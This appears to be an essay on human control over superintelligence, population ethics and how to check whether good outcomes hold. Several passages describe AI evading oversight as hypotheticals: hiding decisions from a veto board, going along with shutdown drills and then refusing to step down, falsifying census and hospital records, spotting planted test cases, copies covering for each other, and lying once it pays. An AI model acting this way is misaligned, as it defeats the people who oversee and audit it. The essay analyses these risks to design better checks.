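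Microsoft is restricting what kind of superintelligence it builds. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in 2025 that "humanist superintelligence" should stay subordinate to people, with limited autonomy and a focus on particular fields. One of his examples is a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a journal's very difficult cases, while doctors managed about 20% at best. A system can be that good at medicine without being able to run a country. But he acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

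In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which turns his idea into rules. Models must accept correction and shutdown, and must not have goals of their own. A model working on its own needs an agreed stopping point and new permission to restart, according to Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026). A model must fail a task if it can finish only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

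Microsoft accepts that these rules may make its models less capable. It had not trained any models on the draft before publishing it, and plans to start using a revised version in 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and admits that written objectives can't guarantee how models will behave.

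The draft also shows how much depends on which humans are in control. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code comes first, then the policies of the business operating the model, then the user's instructions. This order makes sense if a user wants help with a weapon, but it gives the most control to whoever writes the code at Microsoft.

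### Gradual disempowerment

Rules about shutdown don't help much if people never want to shut anything down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of them. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and AI could end that need.

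Wages give people influence over the economy because companies make what people will spend their earnings on. If wages fell from 60% of all income to 6%, many companies would earn more by supplying other automated companies than by supplying people. People without shares or state support would then have little influence over what the economy produced.

Citizens have political influence because rulers need their cooperation. Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on many people being willing to serve as soldiers and officials and to pay taxes. A government with robot police, automated offices and revenue from data centres would need much less cooperation and so have less reason to listen to its citizens.

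Culture is the third channel. When customs depend on their followers to pass them on, those that badly harm their followers tend to die out. As AI systems write, recommend and discuss more of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems or holds people's attention, even if it makes their lives worse.

Losing control in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others. Automated companies can lobby governments, which can ignore complaints if they no longer need voters, while everybody reads reassuring news written by AI. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Each step can also be attractive. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary of Klein's essay, gives the example of Meta's assistant Muse, which can answer messages and make reservations, and becomes more convenient as people give it more access to their personal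 lives.

Critics object that gradual disempowerment is unlikely if each AI faithfully serves its owner. Shareholders would still own the automated companies and could tell them what to do. Voters could ask their own AI advisers whether they were losing influence, and the advisers would warn them if so and help them organise. On this view, people would gradually lose control only if AI were misaligned, or if they understood what was happening and accepted it.

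The objection is strong, but good advice wouldn't remove the competitive pressure to automate that Ball describes in *The Silent Consensus*. Faithful AI would also do little for people who own no shares. So the objection is a reason to think humans as a whole are less likely to lose control, but there is still a serious danger that most people will lose it to the few who own the machines.

### The case against human control

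A human dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy the demand that humans stay in control. Some plans for keeping control could concentrate power in this way. The Harvard Salient reports that Ball's remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and objects that this would create a monopoly. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* states that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy.

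Human control can also entrench mistakes. If slaveholders in 1700 had had an obedient superintelligence, it could have caught every runaway and put down every revolt. People today might use one to make factory farming permanent or to keep digital minds as property.

Waiting for human approval could also mean giving up large benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths by running medicine without human approval, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths.

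A superintelligence that cared about people might govern better than they do. It would have no use for bribes, and it could ask every resident about a new road before building it. Most citizens already have little individual influence over their governments, because one vote among 50 million almost never changes the result. But voters together can remove a bad government, and they would lose this power under a superintelligence that nobody could replace.

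These are good objections to making humans approve every decision. They are much weaker objections to giving people the ability to take power back, because people with that ability could still let a superintelligence do most of the governing.

### Four forms of control

"Control" covers several different powers. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets a demanding standard in *Control Inversion*. For meaningful control, people must be able to understand an AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A win condition also has to specify who holds such powers and what they cover. Four forms of control give different answers:

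| Form of control | What people can do | Main weakness | Do people have it in the world of 2300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop a decision before it takes effect | They have time to review only a few decisions | No |
| Reversal | Undo a decision or take back authority | Some decisions can't be undone | No |
| Collective self-government | Set goals and rules together | AI could shape what voters want | No |
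| Control over one's own life | Choose work, partners, home and beliefs | It doesn't extend to laws or shared resources | Yes |

A general veto would be very hard to use. Suppose a superintelligence makes a million important decisions a day, and 10,000 officials each have time to study ten. Together they can check only 10%. If the superintelligence also chooses which decisions they see, it could hide any they might reject.

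If people can reverse an AI's decisions, the AI can act quickly and people can judge the results, which are often easier to understand than the plans. But nobody can recall a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light, or bring back a species that has left no trace. Reversal also requires people to keep enough skill to manage afterwards. After fifty years of automation, a city might have the legal right to switch off its AI but no longer have anyone who knows how to keep the water clean.

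Under collective self-government, people also decide what AI should aim for. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design such a process. The task is harder if AI systems influence the voters, since a superintelligence could persuade people to vote for its own goals and then obey every vote.

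Control over one's own life is the easiest form of control to combine with powerful AI. One of Microsoft's planned tests checks whether a model declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Such a test would help protect people from an assistant that took over their lives, but the superintelligence of 2300 could pass it easily.

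### Is Alice in control?

The 2025 scenario about Alice and her company's AI, SuperMind, is meant to show how people could direct a system they can't follow. Alice's assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night studying the company's research and turning it into models she can explore. In the morning she questions him for hours, and they narrow the work down to a few key decisions, which she considers over lunch. She doesn't need to understand the technical details, much as a driver can tell that a car has broken down without knowing how to build one.

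Alice doesn't rely on Bob alone. AI systems from another company check his plans, and a human liaison officer, Charlie, talks to him and gives him feedback. Charlie's job is to keep AI systems in touch with what people want. He couldn't catch Bob in a deliberate lie, but other AI systems watch for deception. If Alice stopped paying attention, the company would run well for a long time, but if everybody did, human control would eventually fail. Bob might therefore file a complaint against her.

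Alice can veto Bob's proposals and change the company's direction. In society as a whole, people lead the process that sets the rules and goals for AI. But the scenario takes place after AI has become so capable and widely used that people can no longer force it to do anything. Their control therefore depends on AI systems continuing to want human direction, and on other AI systems noticing if one stops.

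It would also be hard to tell whether Alice makes the decisions. Bob chooses what she sees, and he knows her well enough to predict how she will react. If she accepted his recommendation every time, he might be giving excellent advice, or he might be running the company while her approval was a formality. An independent AI could test this by briefing her on the same choices without knowing what Bob recommended. If her decisions often changed with the briefing, whichever AI briefed her would have more control than she did.

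### Control as part of a win condition

The form of control best suited to a win condition is the power to take authority back, held by people collectively, with a veto only where reversal would be impossible. One version might read:

- Through a process that gives every adult an equal say, people can change or withdraw any authority that AI holds, within ten years and without losing food, medical care or safety.
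- AI takes no major step that nobody could undo unless people have agreed to it through the same process.

The world of 2300 would fail this test, but it would need only a small change to pass. A superintelligence could go on writing the laws and running the economy, provided people could dismiss it. Supporters of government by a caring superintelligence would get most of what they hope for. A world ruled by a dictator with an obedient AI would fail the test, because the other adults would have no say.

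A majority could still use its power badly, so each person would also need the minimum that a flourishing condition includes. An AI could refuse to help a majority persecute a minority and still accept being dismissed.

People would have to use this power occasionally to know that they still had it. A region might run its own hospitals and electricity grid for a month every few years as a drill. But a superintelligence could cooperate with every drill and then refuse to step down when it mattered, and people might no longer have the leverage to remove it.

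Aguirre thinks meaningful control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, because people would be competing with something faster and better at strategy. If he is right, people could stay in control only by holding AI below some level of capability, as OpenAI proposes, or by building AI that would step down willingly. In the second case, their control would be only as reliable as the AI's alignment.

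## Can the three conditions hold together, and how would anyone know?

A growing population, flourishing people and mutual benefit between humans and AI are logically compatible. But all three require land, energy and materials, so whether they can hold together in practice depends on how fast the available resources grow and who gets them.

### More people or more for each

In *Optimum population size*, Greaves asks how many people would produce the greatest total wellbeing in a world with a fixed amount of resources, shared equally. She assumes that consuming more always makes a person better off, that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and that a person's wellbeing is negative below some level of consumption.

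One common formula with these features is

wellbeing = ln(c ÷ c₀)

Here c is what each person consumes, c₀ is the level at which life is barely worth living, and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra person adds their own wellbeing to the total but leaves less for everyone else to consume. With this formula, everyone else's combined loss of wellbeing is always 1. Extra people therefore raise the total until each person's wellbeing has fallen to 1, which happens when everyone consumes about 2.7 times c₀.

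That answer doesn't depend on how rich the world is. On the total view, the best use of a thousand times the resources would be to support a thousand times as many people at the same standard of living.

If the resources could keep 27.2 billion people at the bare minimum, the options look like this:

| People | Bare-minimum shares each | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 billion |
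| 5 billion | 5.4 | 1.7 | 8.5 billion |
| 10 billion | 2.7 | 1.0 | 10 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.4 | 0.3 | 6.1 billion |
| 27.2 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, a population of 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each is about three times as good as one of 1 billion with 3.3 each. If life were barely worth living on $1,000 a year, those levels would correspond to annual incomes of about $2,700 and $27,200 per person. Many people who want humanity to flourish would choose the smaller population.

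Other curves that economists consider plausible give a lower standard of living, between about 1.5 and 2.25 times the bare minimum. Greaves points out that this is still milder than the repugnant conclusion, because the best achievable outcome doesn't leave everyone's welfare close to zero. She also doubts that people have a clear intuition that the standard of living must be higher.

In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, Maskin suggests one reason to demand more. Parents want their children's lives to be really good, so they might have a child only if its wellbeing would exceed some critical level. If that level is 1, the best population in the example falls to 3.7 billion, with everyone's wellbeing at 2. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024) applies a critical level to successive generations and finds that, under some conditions, it is best for a family line to end after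 finitely many.

A flourishing condition with a guaranteed minimum limits the population directly. In the example, 10 billion people can live at a minimum of 1, about 3.7 billion at 2 and 1.4 billion at 3.

Resources aren't fixed, because people produce most of what they use. Maskin expects a larger population to raise output per person at first, as workers specialise, until natural resources run short. Greaves describes a 1969 model by the economist Partha Dasgupta that includes production. If doubling both people and capital always doubled output, the best path on the total view could be endless exponential growth. On a finite planet, doubling both eventually less than doubles output, so the best population settles at a constant size, even on this view, which is the most favourable to large populations.

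Under the logarithmic formula, wellbeing rises each year by the growth rate of resources minus the growth rate of the population. If resources grow by 2% a year and the population by 1%, wellbeing rises by 0.01. But after 300 years, the resources of settlers spreading through space would grow by less than 1% a year. If the population kept growing by 1%, wellbeing would then fall.

Population growth can also undo mutual benefit, even if AI takes nothing from people. Suppose that without AI there would be 1 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 3.3. AI makes ten times the resources available to them, and the population rises to 20 billion. Each person's wellbeing is then 2.6, which is lower than it would have been without AI. People may still be flourishing, and total wellbeing has risen from 3.3 billion to 52 billion. All three conditions can hold in this example only if the population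 grows less than tenfold.

### The return to subsistence

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it uses up any gain in the food supply. Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2009), revived the argument. If people are free to choose how many children to have, he argued, those who inherit a desire for large families will eventually be a substantial part of the population, and their numbers will at least double every century. The economy can't grow that fast forever, he reasoned, so income per person must fall until people can't afford more children.

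If the population doubled every century and the economy every two centuries, income per person would halve every two centuries. If it started at 27.2 times the bare minimum, it would fall to the minimum after about 950 years.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Greaves calculates that if the population had kept growing by 2% a year from 1965, it would reach 48 billion in 2100. Growth slowed instead, and fertility is now so low that population decline looks more likely than overcrowding. Hanson's argument covers a much longer period, though, and depends on whether inherited fertility will reverse the decline, which is unsettled.

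Digital minds could bring the problem on much faster. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will copy herself whenever the copy would find its life worth living. Say lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a copy can live on $2,000. She keeps making copies until pay falls close to $2,000, which is far too little for a human lawyer to live on. Even if nearly every other upload refuses to copy itself, a few willing ones can push wages down this far.

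Hanson is fairly optimistic about this. Total wealth would rise, so people with shares in the right companies could stop working and still get richer. The copies would be poor, but he compares them to parents who prefer children to a life of leisure. Selection weakens that comparison, because low wages would favor minds that don't mind being poor, and the copies' contentment would partly reflect which minds had been willing to multiply.

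In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz describe a similar race between people and independent AI systems. AI keeps getting better both at producing things and at turning resources into more AI, while human reproduction hardly changes. At first the AI systems mostly use things like silicon, which people have little use for, and people gain from trading with them. Later, the growing AI population bids up the price of land and energy. Human numbers can then fall without anyone starving, as more and more people decide they can't afford to give two children the space and education they would want for them.

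Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about wages. New technology may keep wages up for a while by making labour more productive, but in the long run investment can't create more land or energy.

Whether this is a failure depends partly on who counts as human. *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with Hanson, quotes him as saying that the "tiny fraction" of future humans who aren't robots might stay rich, while most of our recognisable descendants live near subsistence. Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considers a worse outcome, in which competition might eliminate leisure, play and eventually consciousness if they don't help minds to multiply, leaving a busy economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

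### Remedies and what they cost in freedom

Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people land they may not sell to AI and permanent rights to a certain amount of energy. They would forbid sales because AI systems may be more patient than people and able to pay more. But the ban would stop a farmer from selling a field to a data centre, even to pay for her daughter's medical treatment. An income that rises with the price of land and energy would leave people freer, though they would depend on whoever paid it. Both schemes assume that AI respects human property.

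Neither scheme settles what a new baby should get. If every baby receives an equal share of a fixed pool, everybody's share shrinks as the population grows. If children only inherit from their parents, each person's holdings halve every generation in a family line where every couple has four children. If the first generation had 27.2 bare-minimum shares each, the fifth generation of their descendants would have 0.85 each, which is too little for a life worth living, because of choices they didn't make.

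Resource rights therefore also need some limit on how many people are created. One option is to let people create a child or a copy only after setting aside enough for it to live well. Everyone born under this rule would have a decent start, but poor people might never be allowed to have children. Giving each person the right to one child would treat rich and poor alike, but a government would then have to decide what to do about a couple expecting their third, and none of its options would be very attractive.

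Greaves notes that population policies range from coercion to mild incentives, and that some, such as providing contraceptives or fertility treatment, help people have the number of children they want. Mild policies are probably enough for biological humans for a long time. They wouldn't be enough for uploads, because a handful who ignored the incentives could soon outnumber everyone else. A shortage of chips might not stop them either. Shiller finds that computing hardware is unlikely to keep the number of digital minds below the billions by 2050, and *Futures with Digital Minds* suggests that energy may become a bottleneck only once large numbers of them exist.

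Hanson argues that a ban on copying would need a world government or very strong international agreements, and that some people would still make copies in secret. Catching them could mean searching private computers everywhere. He would rather tax copies and compensate the people who lose out, but he admits that this takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich when wealth is measured per copy.

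*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post written in response to Hanson, lists other ways to avoid subsistence. A world government could control the population, but it might become a tyranny that nobody can leave. Alternatively, countries with very strong defences could limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out. This would restrict freedom of movement and, as one reply to the post points out, protect only the countries that do it.

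Another reply compares society to a body, in which healthy cells stop dividing in response to signals and the immune system kills most of those that keep dividing. The body is a good example of control without a central planner, but the comparison will not reassure people who value freedom.

Requiring an endowment for each copy seems the least bad of these limits. It restricts only people who can't provide for the minds they create, and copying, unlike pregnancy, is always deliberate. Governments would have to introduce the requirement before copying became common, since the existing copies might otherwise vote it down.

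### What a record can show

Even if the three conditions can hold together for a time, people would need a way to tell whether they do. Computer scientists face a similar problem with programs that are supposed to run forever.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats each run of a program as an endless sequence of states. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that two programs never change the same file at once. If a run breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. However long a user has waited, the answer could still come.

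Lamport explains in *Liveness* that a finite record can show the failure of a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. The record can't confirm that the property will hold forever, because the bad thing could happen tomorrow. It also can't show the failure of a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens, because the good thing could still happen after the record ends.

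Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, though either may be trivial. Neither is trivial in "the human population grows indefinitely". The safety property is that humanity never dies out, and the liveness property is that its population eventually exceeds any given number. Extinction would refute the claim, but a thousand years of decline would not, because the population could still recover. A thousand years of growth wouldn't confirm it either.

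A theory can settle whether human numbers could grow forever, which a population record can't do. The finite supply of matter and energy within reach rules out endless growth, regardless of census figures. Lo and Zhao's model ignores that limit and implies that human numbers will grow forever if the aligned share that selection favours ever passes the required level. Anyone who trusted the model could therefore infer endless growth from one observation.

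"Nobody falls below a minimum" is a safety property, because one starving person is enough to refute it. It remains a safety property if one person in 100,000 is allowed to fall below the minimum, provided that limit applies to each year separately. If the limit applied to the average over all of history, later good years could offset a terrible century, and no record could ever show failure. A promise that anyone who falls below the minimum will eventually get help has the same weakness. A 30-day deadline fixes this, because an inspector can then identify the day the promise was broken.

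"The relationship stays mutual" also sounds like a safety property, since it fails the first time either side does worse than it would have without the other. People would have to estimate that baseline, because even a complete record of history wouldn't contain it. Past gains are also weak evidence about the future here, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's account people benefit from AI for some time before competition for land and energy starts to hurt them.

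### A version people could check

Deadlines and minimum levels can turn each condition into something that a finite record could refute. The version below is an original construction, with thresholds chosen for illustration rather than taken from any published standard:

| Condition | Indicator | Warning level | Review period | Finding that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: each century ends with more people than it began with, up to an agreed ceiling | A census of biological humans, and the number of children women have over their lives | Lifetime fertility below replacement at two reviews in a row | 25 years | Fewer people at the end of a century than at the start, with the ceiling not yet reached |
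| Flourishing: in any year, at most 1 person in 100,000 lacks part of the guaranteed minimum | Visits to 3 million people chosen at random | More than 15 cases | 1 year | More than 40 cases |
| Symbiosis for people: the poorest tenth live better than the poorest tenth did before superintelligence | How much food, housing, energy and medical care they can obtain | A fall at two reviews in a row | 5 years | Less than in the last year before superintelligence |
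| Symbiosis for AI: AI systems keep running and achieve more than they would without people | Results compared with simulations that leave people out, and signs of distress | An advantage of less than 10%, or a lasting rise in distress | 1 year | No advantage at two reviews in a row |

The threshold of 40 cases allows for chance. If exactly 1 person in 100,000 lacked part of the minimum, inspectors would find 30 cases on average in 3 million visits, and more than 40 only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were twice as high, they would find 60 cases on average, and almost certainly more than 40.

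A population can pass the growth test despite a bad decade, but it could also shrink for most of a century before failing. The fertility warning is meant to come earlier, and on current figures it may come soon. Someone also has to choose the ceiling, and a government could hide a decline by setting it low.

The test of whether people benefit compares their living standards with those before superintelligence, rather than with what they would have been without it. This makes the test easy to apply but more lenient every year, because living standards would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Raising the baseline by 1% a year would help, though nobody knows the right rate.

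The AI test is the weakest of the four because it requires knowing the AI's goals, and because a simulation without people may give a wrong estimate of how much they matter.

People should also compare the results with each other. If the population grows faster than the resources available to people, living standards will eventually fail the test even if AI behaves perfectly. A warning is useful only if people still have the power to act on it.

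### Checking evidence that comes from AI

By the time these reviews matter most, AI systems may collect nearly all the data. An AI could then make itself look successful by falsifying the census and the hospital records so that they agree.

Random visits make large lies easy to catch. If an AI falsified the records of 1% of the population, inspectors who made 1,000 visits would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every false record. But they would need about 300,000 visits to have a 95% chance of meeting even one person from a hidden group that made up 1 in 100,000 of the population.

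These figures assume that the AI can't predict whom the inspectors will visit, so the inspectors might choose addresses by rolling dice in public and travel without AI assistance. Because even an hour's warning might be enough to fill a kitchen with food, they could also look for signs that are harder to change quickly, such as children who are short for their age after years of hunger.

Inspectors could also plant fake cases. Suppose 100 volunteers pretend to have lost their homes, and the AI reports 60 of them along with 30 real cases. If it is equally good at finding both kinds, there are probably about 50 real cases. But a superintelligence might recognise the volunteers and report them all, which would make its other reports look more complete than they were.

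A second AI can check the first only if it makes different mistakes. If two systems each missed 10% of cases independently, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. Two copies of one model might miss almost exactly the same 10%, and they might also hide each other's mistakes.

Some claims can be proved. Alpern and Schneider note that programmers prove safety properties by showing that a rule holds at the start and that no step can break it, and prove liveness properties by finding a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as a patient's place in a queue. These proofs can establish claims that no finite record could, and a fairly simple program can check a proof that only a superintelligence could have found.

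An AI might prove in this way that the software running a power grid will never cut off a hospital. The proof would cover only the grid as the AI described it, so people would still have to check that the description was accurate and included events such as floods. Nobody has a description of human flourishing precise enough to prove anything similar about it.

All these methods become less reliable as AI gains more control over what inspectors see and whom they talk to. People could start the visits early, while they can still verify the results for themselves, and record how often AI reports turn out to be accurate. That record would be useful, but "this AI never lies to inspectors" is a safety property, which one proven lie would refute but no record of accurate reports can prove. Even a century of accurate reports would be as consistent with an AI that was waiting until a lie was worthwhile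 as with an honest one.
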